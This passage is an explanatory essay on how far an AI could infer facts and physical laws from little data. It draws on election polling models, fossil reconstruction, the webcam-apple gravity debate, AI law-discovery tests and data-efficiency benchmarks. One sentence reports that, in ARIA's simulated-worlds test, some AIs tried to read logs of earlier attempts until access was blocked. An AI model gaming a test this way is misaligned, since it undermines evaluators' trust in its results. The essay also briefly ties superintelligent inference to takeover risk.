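Suppose the question is whether people support a new reservoir, and the general pattern predicts 50% support in a particular town. Towns typically differ from the pattern by τ percentage points. Individual answers vary by σ, and n people in the town have answered. The best estimate is a weighted average of the local result and the pattern, with

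weight on local data = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

For a yes-or-no question with opinion about evenly split, σ is 50 points. If τ is 5 points and there are ten respondents, the local result gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 250), or 9%. If seven of the ten support the reservoir, the local result is 20 points above the pattern, but the estimate for the town rises by only about 2 points, to 52%.

| Respondents in the town | Weight on their answers | Typical error using their answers alone | Typical error of the combined estimate |
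|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no estimate | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 9% | 15.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 50% | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The prior alone is as accurate as a survey of 100 people in the town. If a superintelligence reduced the unexplained differences between towns from 5 points to 2.5, its prior would be as accurate as a survey of 400. To do that, it would have to find more of the causes of those differences in its records.

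The method is less accurate for unusual towns. Suppose support is 70% because the reservoir would replace a polluted one that only this town uses. On average, seven of ten respondents will express support, but the method will still estimate about 52%. That is 18 points too low, although the estimate's stated error is 4.8 points. If the differences between towns follow a bell curve, only about one town in 16,000 should be at least 20 points from the pattern, so the method attributes the surprising answers mostly to sampling chance. That is correct for nearly every town, but an AI relying on the estimate for this one would be badly misled and would have no good way to notice from ten answers.

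### British constituencies in 2017 and 2024

General elections in Britain are a large public test of such methods, because each constituency elects its own member of parliament and the results soon show which forecasts were right. Polling each of the 650 seats separately would take about 650,000 interviews, so pollsters use multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) instead.

*Bounding MrP* (2026) describes two steps. A statistical model first uses a national survey to estimate how each type of person will vote, taking account of where they live. The pollster then looks up how many people of each type live in a constituency and adds up their predicted votes. For example, a constituency might have 30% of its voters under 40 and 70% older. If 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group back a party, the party's share is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46%. Real models use many more characteristics,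 including how people voted last time. They also pull estimates based on few respondents towards the general pattern, much as in the reservoir example.

In 2017, the polling company YouGov had 55,707 respondents for the 632 seats in England, Scotland and Wales, or about 88 per seat. *Model-Based Pre-Election Polling for National and Sub-National Outcomes* (Lauderdale, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that YouGov's model picked the right winner in 92.9% of those seats. It correctly predicted that Labour would take Canterbury and Kensington, which the Conservatives had held for decades.

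However, a much simpler method, uniform swing, did nearly as well. It takes each seat's result at the previous election and adds the national change in each party's vote. Using the true changes for England, Scotland and Wales, which nobody knew until after the vote, it got 91.8% of seats right, seven seats fewer than the first method, according to figures in Lauderdale (2022), in *MRP*. Doing better than uniform swing with the true changes is impressive, but most of the success of both methods came from local records of how each constituency had voted two years earlier.

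The model also understated the differences between constituencies. When the real gap between Conservatives and Labour was ten points wider in one constituency than in another, the predicted gap was on average only about eight points wider. Lauderdale and colleagues attribute this partly to the pull towards the average that all such models have. They also found that people in strongly partisan places vote differently from people elsewhere with the same recorded characteristics and past vote, so knowing these things about a person does not fully replace knowing where they live.

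The 2024 election was harder to predict. Labour won a landslide, the Conservative vote collapsed, and several independents did well in seats with many Muslim voters. YouGov (2024) again reported that it had called 92% of seats correctly. The independent tally in *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election* puts YouGov at 90.8% and the weakest models at 78.8%. YouGov's score depends on how one counts the ten seats it called ties.

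Hanretty's *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (2024) examines the forecasts he made with the pollster Survation, which did badly. They named the right winner in 83.8% of seats, and the typical error in a party's local share was 5.55 points, counting large misses more heavily than small ones. Assuming a uniform swing across all seats would have given a larger error, 7.61 points. Hanretty then reweighted the survey to match the true national result and ran the model again. The new seat totals were close to the real ones, but the typical local error fell only to 5.08 points, more than 90% of its original size.

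The largest errors were concentrated in a few seats, most of which had a strong independent candidate. One was Blackburn, where the error was nearly 21 points. *Election prediction models* (Rosenbaum, 2024) compared thirteen constituency models, not all of them MRP, and found twelve seats that all of them got wrong, including Blackburn, Dewsbury and Batley, and Leicester South. One pollster, Focaldata, had warned before the vote that its model might underestimate independents in diverse constituencies, but knowing roughly where its prior might fail did not give it the right figures.

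YouGov tried to correct the lack of variety in its constituency estimates with a step it calls unwinding, which spreads them out until they vary about as much as results did at past elections. The company says this helped it call several Conservative seats correctly. Hanretty argues that unwinding can hide problems in the original sample. Unwinding uses general knowledge about how much constituencies tend to vary, so it helps little with a candidate whose appeal isn't represented in the model.

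A superintelligence might still have predicted these results, because it could read all the traces that campaigns leave in local newspapers and on social media. Some of the missing information was also in ordinary survey data. A later review by YouGov (2024) concluded that the model would probably have done better in some key seats if it had separated voters of Indian ethnicity from those of Pakistani or Bangladeshi ethnicity, instead of grouping them all as Asian. The part of the error that no record could have removed is smaller than 5 points, but nobody knows by how much.

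### Cuvier's bone

In 1812, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier argued that someone who knew the laws of anatomy well enough could reconstruct an animal from any single bone, because the parts of a body have to work together. An animal that digests only meat, for example, also needs teeth that can cut meat and limbs that can catch prey. Cuvier had already demonstrated this kind of inference on a small fossil found near Paris. From its jaw, he judged the animal to be a relative of the opossum and predicted that its pelvis would have two extra bones found in marsupials. He then chipped away the stone in front of witnesses and found the bones.

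The English anatomist Richard Owen had a similar success in 1839 with a piece of thigh bone from New Zealand, about six inches long and missing both ends. After comparing it with skeletons in a London museum, he announced that a heavy, flightless bird something like an ostrich had lived in New Zealand. Four years later, crates of bones arrived that proved him right, and the bird is now called the moa. His inference is slightly less impressive because the man offering the bone had told him that, by Māori tradition, it came from a large extinct bird. Owen left open whether the bird was still alive, since that depended on recent events in New Zealand that anatomy couldn't reveal.

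Cuvier's own method gave him the wrong answer for a large claw bone found at Eppelsheim in Germany. He attributed it to a giant pangolin, a reasonable guess given the animals he knew. In 1833, another naturalist attributed teeth from the same deposits to a hoofed mammal, which he named *Chalicotherium*. It was only around 1890 that more complete fossils from France showed that animals of this group had both the teeth and the claws. Chalicotheres were relatives of horses and rhinoceroses, with teeth for eating plants and large claws instead of hooves.

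The opossum and the moa belonged to familiar groups, so Cuvier and Owen could fill in what was missing from other members of those groups. The chalicothere had a combination of features found in no known animal. More skill in comparing its claw with known skeletons would not have helped much, and might have made the mistaken identification as a pangolin more convincing. A reasoner who gives the strange combination some small prior probability can correct the mistake when the teeth are found. If the prior probability is zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero regardless of later evidence.

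### No free lunch

These successes all depend on the new case resembling old ones. Without any such assumption, the mathematician David Wolpert showed in his 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen, if every possible way of assigning answers to cases counts equally.

Suppose a reasoner has seen the decisions of a hundred officials and must predict whether three more will obey or refuse. There are eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally likely whatever the first hundred did, any set of three predictions will get 1.5 right on average, so a superintelligence would do no better on average than someone tossing a coin. This holds even if the first hundred all obeyed, because the assumption removes every connection between past and future cases.

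The usual reply to the theorem is that the actual world has patterns, while nearly all the possible worlds the theorem averages over are noise. In our world, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, planets keep to their orbits, and last election's results help to predict the next. Counting all possible worlds equally is itself a prior, and a strange one, because under it a million sunrises would be no reason to expect another. A prior that favours patterns has done extremely well in our world, so the theorem is not an argument against powerful inference in general.

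But a world with short laws can still contain lists that have no pattern. The thousand independent officials are one example, and the theorem's assumption holds exactly for them. An AI with the records of real officials could measure how far they differ from this example by setting aside some past decisions and predicting them from the rest. If it got 95% right, it would have good reason to trust the patterns it had found for similar officials in similar circumstances. It would have much less reason to trust them for an official who receives a very odd order that appears to come from her own ministry, because few people in the records have been in her position.

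## Could three video frames reveal the law of gravity?

The best-known claim of extreme inference is Yudkowsky's remark about a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. He claimed only that by the third frame, general relativity, Einstein's theory that mass curves space and time, would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He allowed that Newton's older theory, which treats gravity as a force between masses that weakens with the square of the distance, might still seem more likely. He added that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

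The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues against a stronger reading, in which the AI would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after seeing three frames of an apple, and general relativity a fairly high one after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal admits that the passage could mean only that the AI would write the equations down, but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too. The relevant question is whether the frames provide knowledge that the AI could use.

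The weaker reading is interesting only for a system with limited time, which has to choose which theories to consider. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer can run, so it is already considering relativity before it sees any apple. The stronger reading is about what the frames are evidence for, which we can check with some school physics.

### What the frames can measure

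Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and its 480 rows of pixels cover a metre of height, so each pixel covers about 2 millimetres. Three frames span a fifteenth of a second. An apple dropped from rest falls 2.2 centimetres in that time, or about ten pixels. The AI can estimate the acceleration by comparing how far the apple moves between the first two frames with how far it moves between the last two. If it can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, its estimate will typically be wrong by about 5%.

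Under Newton's law, the pull also weakens with distance from the Earth's centre. The centre is about 6,400 kilometres away, so raising the apple by a metre weakens the pull by only one part in three million. To detect that, the AI would need a measurement about 150,000 times more precise than three frames allow. Averaging over many clips helps, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Even if all the errors were random, the AI would need more than twenty billion clips at each height.

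titotal makes a similar point about diminishing returns. The second frame shows that things move and the third that their speed can change, but the 2,001st adds very little to the first 2,000. If each frame were an independent measurement of the same number, the 2,001st would add about 0.0004 bits. A better camera doesn't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel picture taken with the lens cap on contains almost nothing of use.

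According to Newton, two apples side by side should also attract each other. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10^-11 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons,

where G is the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Each apple would accelerate at 2.7 × 10^-11 metres per second squared. (titotal gives a figure about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Alone in empty space, the apples would take about 30 hours to meet. Over three frames, each would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, on titotal's estimate, which is seven billion times as hard.

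titotal goes further and argues that such a film is evidence against Newtonian gravity, because it shows two masses failing to approach each other. That is a mistake if G is small. Newton's theory then predicts that no webcam could see the apples approach, and a theory with no attraction between apples predicts the same pixels, so the film leaves the odds between the two unchanged.

### Rival explanations

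Many other theories predict the same fall. In titotal's examples, the camera might be on a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or an unseen property like electric charge might determine how strongly things are pulled. Even if masses attract each other, the force might weaken with the cube of the distance, or not weaken at all. With only three frames, the AI can't tell these theories apart, so it has to rely on its prior.

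titotal expects a prior that favours simplicity to count against Newton, whose theory requires an off-screen object some 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture and millions of times farther away. But a simplicity prior penalises long descriptions, not large objects, and 10^25 takes hardly more space to write than 10^2. The planet might add only a few dozen bits. The trouble is that three frames can't earn those bits back. If the planet adds 30 bits, the odds against it, compared with a simple constant pull, are a billion to one before the first frame and still a billion to one after the third.

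The spaceship is an awkward example for the sceptic, because general relativity grew out of a very similar idea. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through deep space. Objects the physicist dropped would all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they were made of, just as they would under gravity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, describes how Einstein had this idea in 1907 but didn't find the right equations until 1915.

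A superintelligence that saw two different objects fall together might well think of the same box and begin to explore relativity. That supports the weaker reading of Yudkowsky's claim but does little for the stronger one, because Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple near the Earth's surface differ by about one part in a billion, while the three frames give the acceleration only to about one part in twenty.

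### Cavendish's experiment

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, in an experiment published in 1798. He hung a horizontal rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed much larger lead balls, of about 160 kilograms each, near the small ones. The rod could only turn sideways, so the Earth's downward pull didn't move it. Cavendish enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts and observed it by telescope from outside the room. He then moved the heavy balls to the opposite sides of the small ones and measured how far the rod turned. Any steady influence unrelated to the heavy balls was the same in both positions, so it cancelled out.

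The force in this experiment was tens of thousands of times stronger than the force between two apples, but ordinary air currents would still have hidden it. titotal argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident. This is the best argument in the critique because it holds whatever the AI's prior. Learning about a weak influence requires data in which the stronger influences are absent, constant or known.

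The blade of grass has the same problem. How far it bends depends on its weight and its stiffness, and the AI knows neither. If both were doubled, the blade would look the same.

### Light, short equations and worlds with apples in them

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that the apple's fall is the least informative part of the picture. The frames also record light that has passed through the lens, reflected off the apple's skin and bent in drops of water. Studies of how hot objects glow led to quantum theory, and the equations of electricity and magnetism, which also describe light, led Einstein to special relativity, which he later extended to include gravity. Perhaps a superintelligence could reason from light to gravity in the same way, starting with one good photograph.

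The AI could learn some optics and geometry. titotal accepts that two images of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, one each for the light that gets through a red, a green and a blue filter. Many different mixtures of wavelengths give the same three numbers, which is why a screen without yellow lights can show a yellow lemon. The AI would not know what the filters let through, or how hot the light source was. An instrument that separated the wavelengths would give it far more information.

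Another reply is that general relativity is a short theory, with a central equation that fits on one line. A mind that found curved geometry as easy as people find flat geometry might not think it any more complicated than Newton's law. But the bridge rules connecting the theory to the image would still take more bits than the theory could save in describing three frames, even though an image seems to hold more than enough data to pick out such a short theory. Simplicity also depends on what needs explaining. Relativity may be the simplest theory that covers gravity, light and electricity together, but for a falling apple alone, "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" is shorter than either Newton's or Einstein's theory.

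The most ambitious reply is that the apple's existence is itself evidence about physics. Apples depend on chemistry, and a universe governed by Newton's mechanics alone might not contain apples. The AI could therefore concentrate on laws that allow for apples, cameras and people who build AIs. titotal's prepared answer was that the apple and grass in the post were computer-generated by software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could deduce either theory from how they looked.

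Defenders can answer that somebody in a real universe made the fake images and probably modelled them on real apples. That is true, but this argument depends on what kinds of universe produce animators, and hardly at all on how the apple moves. Nobody knows how well a superintelligence could do with such an argument. The fake images do show that a reasoner can't just assume that what it sees follows the laws of the world outside.

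None of these objections refutes the weaker reading, since a fast mathematician could still put general relativity on a list of possible theories. The stronger reading fails for an AI that has only the webcam. The difference matters for takeover risk because an AI has to know which theory on its list is true before it can use it. As titotal acknowledges, though, any real AI would have more information than this one.

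### How much data Einstein had

Believers in powerful inference like to cite Einstein because he needed so few new observations. Zahavy agrees that Newton's theory was not in crisis. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.

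The anomaly was a slow turning of the orbit, by about 43 arcseconds a century according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), though titotal gives 38. At 43 arcseconds a century, the orbit takes more than four thousand years to turn by the apparent width of the full Moon, so astronomers could only find the anomaly in long and careful records. Einstein's theory gave the right figure without being adjusted to fit. According to the same article, physicists still wanted a prediction of something they didn't already know. The theory also predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggests, which astronomers checked during the eclipse of 1919.

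Einstein needed little new data partly because existing theories already condensed so much old data. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, summed up decades of experiments, and Newton's laws summed up centuries of astronomy. An AI with only three frames would lack this knowledge, but one with a physics library would have it, and Einstein's example suggests that such an AI might get a long way before it needed a new experiment.

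Einstein's example also shows that even a genius can use data inefficiently. In 1913, as Zahavy recounts, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the correct equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations would not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to get back on track. A more careful reasoner could have saved most of that time without any new observations, which is the kind of improvement Yudkowsky has in mind.

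### Finding laws in files and tables

Members of the online forum LessWrong have tried a small version of the decoding task in Yudkowsky's story. The organiser gave them a binary "alien message" with no explanation and two weeks to decode it. They solved it in two days, according to *Alien message contest solution*. A short program had generated the message. One solver, commenting beneath *Contest an alien message*, first noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier number, then found the simple formulas that linked them.

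People can recover a short rule from an unlabelled file, at least if they know it contains one. Another commenter was disappointed that the file used a standard computer format for numbers, which made the first step trivial. Readings from an unknown machine would be harder to interpret. A solver might find enough pattern in them to compress the file and still have no idea whether the numbers were temperatures or distances.

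Computers have been finding laws in data for years. In 2009, researchers at Cornell University gave a program data from a swinging pendulum, and it found Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum, according to BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?*. The physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu later generated data from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Their system recovered all 100 equations, Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* reports.

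These results are impressive, but the researchers had already narrowed the problem considerably. The Cornell team gave its program positions and velocities instead of raw video, told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and used a heavy pendulum that air resistance hardly affects. A critic in an online discussion compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and being amazed when the machine finds the last one. Yudkowsky, who took part in the discussion, agreed that the experiment did not support his claim about superintelligence. In the Feynman test, too, the system received tables of the relevant quantities and only had to find the formula connecting them.

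Planets provide much better data on gravity than apples do, because they show how the pull changes with distance. Neptune is almost 80 times as far from the Sun as Mercury, so the Sun's pull on each kilogram of it is about 6,000 times weaker. In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues used machine learning on solar system data to recover Newton's law of gravitation, which three frames of an apple can't establish.

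Good data does not guarantee that a system will find the law. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on orbits, and it predicted them well without learning Newton's law. Zahavy cites their work as evidence that models can fit data while missing the structure behind it. For many purposes that would not matter. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that ancient astronomers predicted eclipses with no theory of gravity, and that some of today's best weather models contain no explicit equations for the air. A law becomes valuable when circumstances change. Newton's law also applies to rockets, but a model that has learned only how planets move may be useless for them.

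### Invented laws of nature

A language model may state Newton's law only because the law was in its training data. To avoid this problem, the British research agency ARIA invented new laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules quite unlike Earth's. The AI could use three to six simulated instruments in each world and had up to 24 hours to work out the rules. Several copies of a language model divided the work. One made the first observations, another proposed hypotheses, a third chose which to test and a fourth ran the experiments.

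Each model tried each world three times, and ARIA counted the best attempt. The table gives the results for two of the newest models tested.

| Simulated world | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | all but one rule | all rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | no more than 3 of 5 in any | no more than 3 of 5 in any |

These scores are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat laws they have read. But they are somewhat inflated, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not subtract marks for wrong rules. A scientist who proposes five correct laws and ten false ones still has to find out which are correct. Scores rose sharply over the six months before the test, and newer models may well do better.

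The AIs in these worlds could also run repeated experiments, so the test is closer to Cavendish's laboratory than to Yudkowsky's webcam. Even so, three of the worlds had rules that no model found. In early runs, some of the AIs tried to read the logs of previous attempts, until ARIA blocked access. Finding the answer there would have meant matching clues to records rather than discovering a law.

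A more recent test measured how well AI systems apply known physics. The Russian article *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in their own solutions. The one problem it failed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Most physical laws are differential equations, so this was a small example of inferring a law from data. The other models failed it too, but it was a single, ambiguously worded problem, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI systems can infer laws.

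### Can a language model make Einstein's leap?

Zahavy argues that today's language models could not have invented general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given assumptions, induction is finding patterns in many examples, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He finds it plausible that a model could derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but he thinks it could not come up with those assumptions itself.

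Zahavy argues in part that AI systems learn by reducing their errors, and Newton's theory made almost none. A system built only to fit the data better would have had no reason to rethink space and time, and might have added the planet Vulcan instead. Zahavy believes that Einstein was able to rethink them by imagining what it would feel like to fall, and proposes that AI systems will need simulated worlds in which to try such things out. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he does think language models can perform an ordinary form of abduction, choosing the best of several known explanations as a doctor does with a set of symptoms.

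There is a gap in the argument from small errors, which can be seen in Zahavy's own paper. He says a modern AI could plausibly notice that Maxwell's equations, with their constant speed of light, conflict with Newton's absolute time. Such a conflict is a reason to look for a new theory, even if each existing theory fits its own data almost perfectly. Zahavy also claims that the solution requires something like bodily experience, based mainly on Einstein's recollections of how he thought. Those recollections are good evidence about Einstein, but they don't show that there is no other way to reach the same idea. Even if language models have this limit, a superintelligence might not, because it might work quite differently.

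Shalyt and colleagues are also unimpressed by AI's record so far. They list new solutions and new formulas that AI has discovered, but put a question mark for new mathematical frameworks, the category that includes general relativity. They think the missing skill is asking the right questions, and unlike Zahavy, they don't tie it to physical sensation. They observe that new frameworks often begin where data is sparse, so this gap bears directly on the strong claim.

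Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this by training an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects a system to pass within a decade. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a broader version in *The Einstein Test* that also uses other known breakthroughs.

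The cutoff date for the AI's library is hard to choose. *Introducing talkie* describes a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, but by then general relativity was in the textbooks. Even 1911 may be too late to settle the argument with Zahavy. Einstein thought of the accelerating box in 1907 and had published the idea by 1911, so the AI could simply read about the leap it was supposed to make. Passing would still be a remarkable feat of mathematics, but to test the leap itself, the library would have to end before 1907.

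## How much data do current AI systems need to learn something new?

The language model talkie, which was limited to English from before 1931, was trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a child hears by about age twelve. Yet once trained, a large model can often learn an unfamiliar task from two or three examples. Data efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, therefore looks very poor if the training data is counted and excellent if it is not. A superintelligence arriving in a new locality would already be trained, but people disagree about what that training must contain.

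### Learning a language from scratch

A child can acquire a first language from fewer than 100 million words. Developers typically train large language models on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times the child's total.

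The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the model also learns law, chemistry and several languages that the child doesn't know, and the child takes in more than words. At the megabit of vision per second assumed in the Arbital dialogue, a child who is awake twelve hours a day takes in about 24 terabytes by the age of twelve. Llama 3's training text comes to about 60 terabytes, only 2.5 times as much. But most of the child's visual data is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without it.

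Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on a child-sized dataset of under 100 million words, or under 10 million in a stricter track. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules let a model go through the text ten times and set no limit on computing power. One test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". After the first round, the organisers reported that the winning models had outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

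The amount of language a child encounters is enough for a machine to learn a good deal of grammar, but far too little for today's methods to produce anything like a twelve-year-old, who can also explain a joke or plan a birthday party. Recent progress has come partly from better training exercises. The 2025 BabyLM challenge's winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in blanks, and its training procedure adjusted which words to blank out as it went along. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to this year's challenge.

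*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that when a model trains on so little text, its built-in biases dominate what it learns. Those biases come from its architecture, its starting weights and the method that adjusts those weights, and they act much as the prior did in the reservoir survey with ten respondents. A BabyLM score therefore partly measures how good a starting point the researchers have designed. Evolution shaped a child's starting point over a very long time, through a great deal of experience that the 100 million words don't include.

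### Scarce text and plentiful computing

Developers have had little reason to use less data while the web still had more of it. That is changing because computing power grows much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. The researchers trained larger networks on the same text repeatedly and penalised large weights more heavily to discourage memorisation. They also trained several networks separately and combined them into an ensemble.

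With all these measures, training on 200 million tokens worked as well as training on about a billion with the ordinary recipe, a 5.17-fold reduction in data. This figure is an extrapolation to the best performance that ever larger models and ensembles would approach. Much of the gain survives in a practical system, since a single model an eighth of the ensemble's size kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling. When the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematical text, they needed 17.5 times less data than with the usual method.

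These gains support Yudkowsky's view that current AI systems leave much of the information in their data unused. The techniques are ordinary, and all of them use more computation to learn from less data. A superintelligence would presumably have abundant computation. But the gains are still small compared with the gap in data efficiency between Llama 3 and a child. Closing a gap of a hundred thousand times would take seven independent improvements of 5.17 times each, and nobody knows whether that many exist.

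### Learning from examples in the prompt

A trained language model can also learn without further training, by continuing the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt (the text it responds to). Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it loses what it learned once the prompt is gone.

Suppose a prompt contains "2 → 4" and then "3 →", and the model has to supply the next number. The rule might be doubling, adding two or squaring, and these rules occur in the training text in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%. All three turn 2 into 4, so the example doesn't distinguish them, and the best forecast is 50% for 6, 30% for 5 and 20% for 9. If the prompt then includes "3 → 9", only squaring fits, and the model can answer 16 for 4 with confidence.

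This is Bayesian updating, with the frequencies in the training text as the prior. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because training rewards accurate predictions across widely varied text, and the predictions with the lowest average error weigh each possible rule by how common it is and how well it fits the prompt so far. Real models only approximate this. For instance, changing the order of the examples can change their answers, which shouldn't happen if the order carries no information.

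Two examples were enough here because the prior had already ruled out nearly everything else. Identifying squaring among the three candidates took only 2.3 bits of information. The method would fail on a list with no pattern, such as the decisions of the thousand independent officials, however much text the model had read.

### TabPFN

The clearest case of a learned prior is TabPFN, a network that fills in a missing column of a table, such as which patients on a ward have a certain disease. For 20 years the best tools for this were gradient-boosted decision trees, which build many small flow charts, each correcting the errors of those before it. They start from scratch on every table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN on about 130 million synthetic tables so that it would not have to start from scratch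 on each new one.

A computer program makes each table by drawing a random web of causes and effects, sending random numbers through it and recording some of the results as columns. It then hides part of one column, and the network predicts the missing values. Over millions of tables, the network becomes good at working out which columns matter and how. When a user supplies a real table, the network reads the complete and incomplete rows together, compares cells along the rows and down the columns, and makes all its predictions in one pass, without separate training on that table.

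In tests on classification, where the answer is one of several categories, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours. According to the University of Freiburg, where several of the researchers work, it also needs only half as much data as the previous best model to reach the same accuracy. Halving the data is useful to a hospital with 200 patients in its records, but it is a much smaller gain than the one in speed.

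The prior helps most when the table is small. Prior Labs (2025), which develops TabPFN, gave the limits of the published version as 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 categories. A table with more rows than that supplies much of the information the prior would have, so methods that learn from scratch are at less of a disadvantage. The company recommends its later *TabPFN-2.5* for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and now advertises a version that handles 10 million rows. These are the company's own figures for how much data the software can process, so they don't show at what table size TabPFN loses its lead.

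TabPFN's "vast earlier data" was generated by a program, not collected from millions of real tables. The program produced many variations on the researchers' own assumption about what causes and effects tend to look like, and that assumption turned out to fit a lot of real tables in medicine and economics. An AI could give such a network a table of 500 officials, with their ranks, ages and past objections, and have it predict whether the night manager will obey. If those columns are related to obedience, the network will probably find the relationship quickly. If they are not, a good answer will be close to the general rate of 80%, because the table doesn't include the car-park conversation.

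### ARC-AGI-3

A newcomer to a town or an office has to find out what to look at, unlike a system that is given a completed table. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system does this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, 110 of them private, in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including a click and an undo key. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

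The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Beyond that, the official test stops the attempt. (A level score can rise somewhat above 100% for beating the baseline, but the total cannot.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as long on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%.

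The foundation set the baseline by having ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked those who finished by how few actions they used and took the person in the middle, or just above. A game qualified if two of the ten completed it, so an average person would score well below 100%, although the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. An AI that completed only the first level of each five-level game, at the slowest pace allowed, would have scored 0.27%, so the leading models were barely getting past the first level. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% under other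 conditions.

| Model, 2026 | Conditions | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | common to all providers | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | common to all providers | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | common to all providers | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

Entrants in the benchmark's public competition face a separate set of hidden games and a nine-hour limit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in that competition, which is not comparable with the figures above.

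Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each screen to a model and each action back. The Standard harness treats all models alike and gives each one only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much these features affect scores. With both enabled, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

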